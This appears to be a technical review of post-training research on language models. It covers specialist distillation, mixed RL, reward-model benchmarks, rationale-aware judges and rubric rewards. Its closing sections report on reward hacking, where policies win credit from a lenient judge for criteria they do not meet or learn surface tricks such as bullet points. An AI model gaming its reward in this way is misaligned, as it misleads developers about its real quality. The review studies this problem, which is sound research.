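Models that solved more problems tended to be better at judging final answers (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging reasoning (−0.53). The first correlation may overstate the evidence for self-judging, because a judge that accepts every answer is right more often when the model it judges makes fewer mistakes. On the 2024 AIME problems, the model solved 56.0% before reinforcement learning and 81.2% after mixed training, so accepting every answer would have given judging scores of about 56 and 81. The actual scores were 72.9 and 86.7, so the judge's lead over accepting every answer shrank from about 17 points to about 6.

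The collapse in judging reasoning after mixed training was worst for instruction following, where the score fell from 72.3 to 27.5. The team argues that a judge shown only a plan to follow an instruction will overlook failures to carry it out. But this model followed 93.5% of the instructions correctly in the main evaluation, so a score of 27.5 means that the judge rejected at least 70% of the correct responses, which is the opposite error. The team counted any output without a readable verdict as a rejection, so part of the collapse may be a failure to use the requested format.

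The study did not train any of the models to judge. DeepSeek trains its model to do so, which could prevent such a decline. All four benchmarks also have checkable answers, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would grade an essay. Still, the results show that a model can get better at answering while getting worse at judging. They also support training the domains separately, because both ways of combining specialists preserved much more of the ability to judge reasoning than mixed training did.

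### Ten specialists, ten scorers

DeepSeek trains each specialist by fine-tuning the base model on examples from one domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, and then applying GRPO with prompts and rewards for that domain. It also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties and context limits. It then trains a single student from more than ten of these specialists by on-policy distillation, the method that RM-OPD used for judges. This stage replaces the mixed reinforcement learning used in the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

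Training the specialists separately removes the need for a common reward scale. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, rescaled their chat scores to bring them closer to the mathematics rewards. A conversation specialist isn't trained on mathematics rewards, so its developers can use any scale that works for conversation. They can also choose a different kind of scorer for each specialist, or stop training one as soon as it starts to exploit its reward. A writing specialist that grades its own work only needs to judge writing well.

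During distillation, all the teachers' grades are in the same unit. If a teacher gives a token twice the probability that the student gave it, the grade is +0.69, whether the token is part of a proof or a poem. DeepSeek combines the teachers $\pi_{E_1}, \dots, \pi_{E_N}$ in the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and the weight $w_i$ reflects the importance of specialist $i$. On each prompt, the student is supposed to learn from the relevant specialist. DeepSeek still has to decide how much each domain counts, but it now makes that decision through the weights and the choice of prompts. Response length matters as well, as the Open-MOPD experiments showed.

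DeepSeek also changed how it measures the divergence between student and teacher. Most earlier work estimated this from only the token the student wrote. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the teacher gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. The estimate is then 0.69, −0.69 or 0, depending on which token the student writes. Its average is 0.21, but any single estimate can be far off. DeepSeek instead compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which gives 0.21 each time. It reports that the single-token estimate often made training unstable.

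The full comparison requires a lot of data because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. A response of 10,000 tokens would require over a billion probabilities from each teacher. DeepSeek stores only the output of the teacher's last hidden layer at each position and recomputes the probabilities as needed to train the student. It keeps the teachers' weights in central storage and loads them on demand.

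### From MiMo-V2-Flash to Kimi K3

Other developers combined policies in this way before DeepSeek. The Chinese company Xiaomi described its model MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the large models whose developers distilled several specialists into one. *To Mix or To Merge* groups it with GLM-4.5, a 2025 model whose developers also trained on each domain separately and then combined the results. DeepSeek cites older work on distillation from a single teacher, including the article by Thinking Machines.

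Moonshot adopted the approach for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3*, a review of the technical report, Moonshot trained policies in three areas (general tasks, agent tasks and coding) at three levels of reasoning effort. Diogenes, in study notes on the same report also titled *Kimi K3*, counts nine specialists. Moonshot distilled them into one model and capped the reward that a teacher could give for a single token, so that a few extreme disagreements would not dominate. The review does not cover how Moonshot scored open-ended responses or whether K3 still judged itself as K2 did.

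### Mixed and separate training compared

DeepSeek writes that distillation practically avoids the performance loss often seen with mixed reinforcement learning, but its account of the method doesn't compare the two. *To Mix or To Merge* compares them using NVIDIA's public training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, with 10,000 to 22,000 prompts per domain. Each specialist trained for 400 steps and the mixed policy for 1,000, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. Distilling the five specialists took another 300 steps. In the table, the specialist column shows how the specialist in each test's domain scored.

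| Test | Before | Specialist | Distilled | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
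| IFEval (instructions) | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

The distilled model leads the mixed one by 0.4 points on average, which is too little to matter in single training runs. Its largest lead, on LiveCodeBench v6, comes from about four problems. Both models beat the specialists on average, so the domains helped each other more than they interfered. On the tool-use test, for example, both combined models outscored the tool-use specialist, even though none of the other four specialists improved noticeably on it.

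The two models differ more on some individual problems than they do on average. On one AIME 2025 problem, the mathematics specialist succeeded in 5% of attempts and the mixed model in 55%. On another, the success rate fell from 81% for the specialist to 58% for the mixed model.

Mixed training also used only 58% as much computation. It took 10,051 GPU-hours, compared with 15,779 for training the five specialists plus 1,452 for distillation. When the team cut each specialist to 200 steps, so that each approach had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in total, the combined model averaged 57.0 and the mixed one 61.2.

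Ties-merging can combine existing specialists without further training. It adds up the changes that training made to each specialist's weights, after discarding small changes and those whose sign conflicts with the majority. The merged model averaged 61.0, only 0.6 points below distillation, while simply averaging the weights gave 53.7. The team suggests that developers prefer distillation because they can adjust the teachers' weights and schedules along the way.

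Separate scorers are best suited to handling rewards that differ in scale or noise across domains, and the experiment leaves out that problem. It included no reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation, and all of its rewards came from rules that gave 1 or 0, so the domains already shared a scale and no judge could make one domain's rewards noisier than another's.

### Repairing mixed training

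Cai and colleagues studied that harder combination, with exact rewards for mathematics and scores from the main Skywork model for chat. They trained on about 8,500 mathematics prompts and 7,500 requests from real chatbot users, going through each set twice. Their remedy, modular gradient surgery, removes conflicts between the domains' gradients separately in each module of the network, such as an attention block. Global surgery makes the same correction once for the whole network, so a conflict in a few modules can change the update everywhere.

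The table shows averages over three mathematics tests and three chat tests. One of the chat tests allows negative scores.

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, chat | Llama, mathematics | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
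| Mixed, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Interference was much more serious here than in *To Mix or To Merge*, especially for chat. On the Qwen model, a chat specialist scored about 48 in chat, ten points more than the mixed policy. To explain the gap, the team points to the variety of a policy's output, which mathematics training usually reduces and chat training increases. A policy trained on mathematics first began chat training with less variety to explore, and it gained less. Unequal reward scales do not explain the gap, because the team used GRPO with division by the standard deviation.

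Changing the mixture did not solve the problem. Even with 90% mathematics prompts, the Qwen policy still scored below the mathematics specialist. Modular surgery brought it within two points of that specialist and above the chat specialist, without any distillation.

The overall averages make the improvement look more general than it is. On Qwen, modular surgery raised the average over all 11 benchmarks by 4.5 points, but three of those points came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. On Llama, it averaged 30.2, against 30.1 for global surgery, and scored slightly lower than ordinary mixing in mathematics. The evidence for working module by module is stronger with a third domain. When the team added instruction following on Llama, ordinary mixing averaged 27.3, global surgery 30.3 and modular surgery 32.6.

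The team also tried averaging the weights of separately trained Qwen specialists, which kept the mathematics score at 59.6 but reduced chat to 6.9. The main comparison does not include distillation, so it doesn't show whether surgery could replace DeepSeek's approach. Surgery also needs a separate gradient for every domain and compares each domain with every other. The team reports negligible overhead with two or three domains, but ten would require 90 comparisons in each module.

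### What distillation does not carry over

A distilled model that matches its teachers' scores may still have lost abilities that the training prompts do not exercise. Wang and colleagues looked for such losses in Qwen3-8B, a model that can already reason well. They trained three specialists, each on a different set of mathematics problems, and distilled them into copies of the original model, first one at a time and then in combination. The students did well on the two easier benchmarks, and those with one teacher averaged 97% of that teacher's score. The next table shows how far scores on three harder sets of competition problems fell below the original model's.

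| Training | Average loss on harder problems (points) |
|---|---|
| One specialist, reinforcement learning | 11.4 |
| One specialist, distilled | 8.6 |
| Several sets, mixed reinforcement learning | 15.7 |
| Several specialists, distilled | 11.2 |

Distillation still caused losses, but they were smaller than with mixed training, which favors DeepSeek's choice. The specialists had themselves become worse at the harder problems, so the students may have inherited the weakness. To check this, the team used a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, which is better than the student at most of these problems, but the student still lost three points. When the team replaced 10% of the grade-school problems with a broader set, the student did better than the original model on all five benchmarks. The narrow choice of prompts therefore seems to have caused much of the loss.

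Another remedy that requires few resources is to add some coding prompts on which the original model acts as the teacher. In one experiment, this raised the student's score on AIME 2025 by 6.7 points to 67.5, slightly above the original model's. Accuracy on grade-school problems fell by only 0.2 points.

Many real tasks need the skills of several specialists at once. Wang and colleagues trained students on two skills separately and then tested them on tasks that combine both. After training on code and tool use, the distilled student solved 8.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which requires repairing real software, compared with 7.8% for a policy from mixed training and 6.6% for the original model. After training on code and long documents, the distilled student improved at both, but its score on questions about large collections of code stayed at 44%. The policy from mixed training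 scored 46%, a difference of one question in 50.

Across all these combined tasks, the distilled students scored 24% below the best teacher. Smaller students would probably fall short anyway, because the teachers were stronger models from outside the students' own training. The lack of progress on large collections of code is more worrying, because the students had improved at both of the skills involved.

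DeepSeek's training prompts presumably cover much more than these did, which should reduce such losses. Its models are also far larger, but size alone may not help much. The team still did not consider the limitation minor after a small preliminary test with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team did little to tune the mixed training, so more careful tuning could reduce its disadvantage.

In one artificial setting, the team trained tiny networks on two arithmetic operations separately, then tested them on combinations of the two. The distilled networks stopped improving at 80% to 90% accuracy, and the one trained with mixed reinforcement learning eventually surpassed them. Distillation teaches a student only to match its teachers' probabilities, whereas a verifier can reward a correct answer that no teacher would have given. DeepSeek-V4's post-training ends with distillation, so no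 verifier checks how well the student combines what it learned from different specialists at that stage.

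## R-Align: equal benchmark scores, different training results

The evidence for DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and the RM-OPD judge comes from benchmarks, because their developers did not report training a policy with them. Developers who choose a judge by its benchmark score assume that a more accurate judge will produce a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for scalar reward models.

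### Six domains and one average

Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests that developers also run on policies, so a reward model's score could correlate with the policy's score only because the prompts overlapped. RewardBench 2 takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
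| Focus | 495 | Prefer an answer to the question over answers to slightly different questions |
| Factuality | 475 | Notice subtle factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer refusal or compliance, whichever fits the request |
| Mathematics | 183 | Recognize the correct solution |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Check constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers alike |

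In the first five domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones. The reward model gets credit if it scores the good one highest, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. A model that gives red an 8, green a 7 and brown a 4 meets both conditions. If it gives green a 5 instead, the order is still correct, but a policy would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

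The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$N$ selection, which does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

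Malik and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. They used the version from before preference training because stronger models got so many answers right that it hardly mattered which response was selected. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average score of the responses each one selected was 0.87. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to performance in best-of-N selection.

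### The same reward models in PPO training

The team then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models in separate runs. The table shows results for five of them. The last column gives the policy's average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
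| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu, with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very poor reward model ruined the policy, but above a modest benchmark score, further gains made little difference to the policy. Nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7.

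The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at selecting responses but almost useless for training. Its base model, Llama 3.1 Instruct, comes from the same pre-trained model as Tulu 3, but Meta and the Allen Institute for AI trained them separately from there. All three reward models built from Llama Instruct had this problem, and the policies trained with them averaged 54.5 to 56.4. Weakening the penalty for drift did not close the gap.

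The PPO prompts also mattered. Two reward models built from Tulu 3 but trained only on Skywork's preference data produced policies averaging 57.0 and 58.5, probably because PPO used Tulu prompts. Without the three poorest reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, because the mismatched reward models happened to score well on the benchmark. RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench showed the same pattern.

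Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model. This preference cannot be the whole explanation, since the Llama-based reward models did very well at selecting among responses that Tulu generated. How far each method moves from the original policy may explain more. The KL divergence between best-of-N selection and the original policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for 16 responses, because every response is still sampled from the original policy. PPO can move the policy much further, to responses on which a mismatched reward model makes larger errors.

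A mismatch does not always do this much damage. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen policies with a Llama-based Skywork reward model and got large gains in conversation. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would still look good in their results. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of downloading the reward model.

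### Two judges, two outcomes

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in judges that explain their verdicts. They compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose Alibaba model not trained as a judge, with RRM-32B, a larger model that other researchers had trained for judging. On three benchmarks, the two judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The team then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, by PPO on prompts from LMArena. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a fixed answer from another model, STEP3-VL-10B. The reward was +1 if the policy's response won and stayed within a length limit, and −1 otherwise. The limit was 60% above the fixed answer's length when that answer was short, falling gradually to 40% when it was long. The policy's reasoning did not count toward the limit. All other settings were the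 same in both runs.

The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average over eight tests of mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and conversation kept rising, from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B as the judge, the average collapsed during training, which a developer who watched only the reward would have missed. Lai and colleagues show the collapse in a graph but don't give a final score. The correlations they report imply an average of about 54.8 for this policy, though it may have been lower at another point in training.

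### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues trace the difference to what they call spurious correctness, in which a judge picks the right response but gives an unsound reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and they froze in front of everyone. One response sympathizes and gives some advice in a bulleted list. The other explains the role of the amygdala in anxiety and tells the user to practice more. The judge correctly prefers the first response, but its reason is that the bullet points make the response easier to scan. The reference rationale is that the first response acknowledges the user's feelings and the second is cold.

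On this pair, both reasons lead to the same verdict, and a benchmark that checks only verdicts gives full credit. During training, the policy also writes responses in which warmth and bullet points do not go together. Suppose that the fixed answer is a mildly sympathetic paragraph. The rewards would then be

| New response | Judge that looks for sympathy | Judge that looks for bullet points |
|---|---|---|
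| Warm, with bullets | +1 | +1 |
| Warm, in a paragraph | +1 | −1 |
| Cold, with bullets | −1 | +1 |
| Cold, in a paragraph | −1 | −1 |

With the second judge, the policy learns to add bullet points and has no reason to be kind.

To measure how often this happens, the team needed a reference rationale for every pair. HelpSteer3 includes comments from human reviewers, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro combined into one explanation. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini received only the correct label and wrote a justification for it. Gemini then served as a meta-judge, identifying the decisive points in each reference and checking whether the judge had named them. Vague remarks such as "A is more detailed" did not count. Based on this check, Gemini accepted or rejected the judge's rationale.

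If $A$ is the share of correct verdicts and $S$ is the share of those verdicts with a rejected rationale, the judge gets both the verdict and the rationale right in a fraction

$$F = A\,(1 - S)$$

of cases. The table gives all three quantities in percent. The team split RewardBench 2 into pairs and left out Ties, so guessing would give 50% and scores are higher than on the original version.

| Benchmark | Judge | Correct verdicts ($A$) | Of these, rationale rejected ($S$) | Both correct ($F$) |
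|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen3-14B | 87.9 | 20.1 | 70.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | RRM-32B | 88.5 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| PPE preference | Qwen3-14B | 65.2 | 36.9 | 41.1 |
| PPE preference | RRM-32B | 65.1 | 62.4 | 24.5 |

The exact rates are open to doubt. A model asked to justify a given label can invent a plausible reason, and a judge with a different but valid reason would be marked wrong. Gemini 3 Pro also has the lowest rejection rates of all the judges tested, as might be expected, since it wrote the references and graded the answers. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models from other developers rarely fail the test either. GPT-5 with extended reasoning, for example, had rejection rates of 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%. On 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, Gemini's decisions agreed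 well with those of human annotators (F1 score of 0.90). The gap between the two judges is also large on HelpSteer3, where people supplied the reasons.

The comparison does not prove that bad rationales caused the collapse. Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the policy, and that alone could have helped, as it did in the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues.

### Rewarding the rationale as well as the verdict

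For a cleaner test, Lai and colleagues trained two judges from each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using the same data and changing only the reward. One judge in each pair earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, the kind of reward that the RM-OPD team also criticized. The R-Align judge earned 1 only if the verdict was correct and the meta-judge accepted the rationale. Gemini would have been too expensive for so many decisions, so they used the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the meta-judge. It agreed closely with Gemini, with F1 scores of 84 to 91 out of 100.

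When training rewarded only the verdict, the larger judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with a rejected rationale also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

The next table shows what happened when each judge trained the Qwen3-8B policy. The average covers eight tests, five of which appear here.

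| Judge | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | WildBench | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 67.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 72.8 | 26.5 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 64.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 79.4 | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 58.3 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 64.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 89.2 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 64.1 | 50.5 | 29.6 | 83.7 | 51.0 | 59.1 |
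| 14B, verdict only | 64.8 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 88.1 | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 67.2 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 60.2 | 61.7 |

R-Align therefore improved the trained policy as well as the judge. Policies trained with R-Align judges scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher on average than those trained with verdict-only judges. The benchmark was most clearly misleading for the 8-billion-parameter judges. Verdict-only training raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with that judge averaged half a point less than the policy trained with the original judge.

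Most of the improvement over the starting policy is in conversation, which WildBench and Arena-Hard test. In mathematics and science, R-Align mainly reduced the drop in scores, and neither R-Align policy beat the starting policy on any of the three tests. The smaller R-Align judge also produced the worst result on IFBench, where the policy's score fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

Lai and colleagues report that a judge's accuracy correlated weakly with the average score of the policy trained with it, at 0.22 to 0.38 on the three benchmarks. The share of cases with both the verdict and the rationale correct correlated much more strongly, at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the six judges in the table above, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still predicts policy scores better, but six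 judges from one model family are too few to establish by how much.

### Counting the reasons that people gave

Alibaba's Qwen team took a similar approach in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, but relied more on human reasons. They split the reviewers' comments in HelpSteer3 into separate points, usually about four per pair. A language model then matches the judge's reasons with these points, and each reason can match only one point. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human points that its reasons match.

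In one case, a user asks for short advertisements for "Tips" with a limit of 100, which the human reviewers took to mean characters. They preferred the second of two responses. They noted that the first never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second response, but because its heading gave the length as under 100 characters and because it used emoji. Its rationale included none of the reviewers' four points. The larger o3 chose the same response, and its rationale covered three of the points, including the excess length. Over the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the reviewers' points.

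For training, the team multiplies a score for the reasons by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. If people gave $n$ points, the reward for a correct verdict is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. With four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match earns $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it earns only 0.16. The judge thus learns to put the important reasons first. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

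Verdict-only training again made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. A judge with 30 billion parameters was also more accurate with the combined reward, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training.

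The team then trained a policy with each of these two judges and tested both policies on Arena-Hard. The improvement clearly carried over to the policy in creative writing, where it scored 69.1 with the new judge and 62.0 with the verdict-only judge. On the test's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error. The team reports no policy results on separate tests of mathematics, programming or safety.

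### Reusing criteria from human critiques

Written human reasons are expensive, and most preference data has none. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, stretches a small supply of them. Its training data contains 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label. During training, a rubric generator writes up to five points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second model, the verifier, marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

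$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e},$$

so a false claim costs more than an omission. A correct verdict earns $1 + 0.5q$ and a wrong one earns 0. A critique with two matched points, one missing and one incorrect has a $q$ of 0.57 and earns 1.29 if the verdict is right. In the presentation example, the judge that mentioned only bullet points would still earn 1, whereas R-Align would give it nothing.

The rubric generator first learns from the human critiques. On pairs without human critiques, it receives a higher reward for rubrics that score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. The method needed this continued training to outperform verdict-only training. With Gemma3-12B as the judge, the full method averaged 70.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for verdict-only training and 66.7 when the rubric generator stopped updating after the human critiques.

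The verifier's notes also help when all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. The judge then revises one attempt using the notes, without seeing the correct label. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original attempt. After training, the judge works without the rubric generator or the verifier.

To test the judges in policy training, the team had each one rank eight responses per prompt in a knockout tournament, where a response drops out after two losses. The rank determines the reward, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. The next table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

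| Judge | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdict only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen team's method | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH also improved the policy, by two to three points over the verdict-only judge on each test. These tests don't have separate scores for mathematics or programming. Of the three methods, only R-Align has separate policy results in those domains.

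In this experiment, the Qwen team's method did slightly worse than the verdict-only judge, which seems to contradict the team's own results. But the method needs a human critique for every pair, so its judge learned from only the 12,000 pairs that had one, while the verdict-only judge learned from all 60,000.

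## Rubric rewards in medicine and science: gains that other judges do not confirm

R-Align and EnGRICH use written reasons to train a judge. Developers can also write criteria for each prompt, have a judge grade every response against them, and use the grade as the reward. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own responses this way. The method suits medicine and much of science, where a good answer has several parts and often no single correct wording. But a policy can learn to earn higher grades without writing better answers.

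### How a list of criteria becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI developed the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), using about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

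A judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The reward always lies between 0 and 1. A rubric whose only criterion is a match with the reference answer gives the same reward as a verifier, so RLVR is a special case of rubric rewards. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which a response earns by avoiding the mistake.

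One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction can cause harm. The table applies the rubric to two invented responses. The short one recommends 150 mEq and explains why the dose is only partial. The detailed one works through the formula, discusses the patient's blood values and recommends the full 780.

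| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Detailed answer, strict judge | Detailed answer, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
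| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The short answer gets no credit for the formula because it gives the dose without any calculation. It earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6 of the 5.3 points, or 0.49.

A strict judge scores the short answer higher. But two of the criteria have two parts, and the detailed answer meets one part of each. A lenient judge that counts a criterion as met when only one part is satisfied ranks the detailed answer first, although it is riskier, and GRPO then trains the policy toward it.

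Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it doesn't show which criteria earned the reward.

### First results

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared single ratings made with and without a rubric. The rubric produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

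In a separate experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric from a model without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric from a model with the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8 |

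Turning the reference answer into criteria added 4.2 points over comparing responses with it directly. Rubrics the model wrote without a reference answer did almost no better than that direct comparison. In another test, removing all the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so some of the gain could come from habits that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so it avoids this problem.

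### Credit for criteria that responses do not meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the gain from rubric rewards other judges would confirm. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated criteria. In each domain, they used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another.

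Three outside judges that had no influence on training then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three outside judges rejected. If a policy newly earns credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject the same four, the rate is 40%.

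| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with outside judges before training (%) | Wrongly credited criteria before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | 19.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

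The exploitation rate could rise somewhat without any new exploitation, because many of the verdicts that have just changed are ones the judge got wrong by chance. These errors make up a larger share of the changes once real improvement slows.

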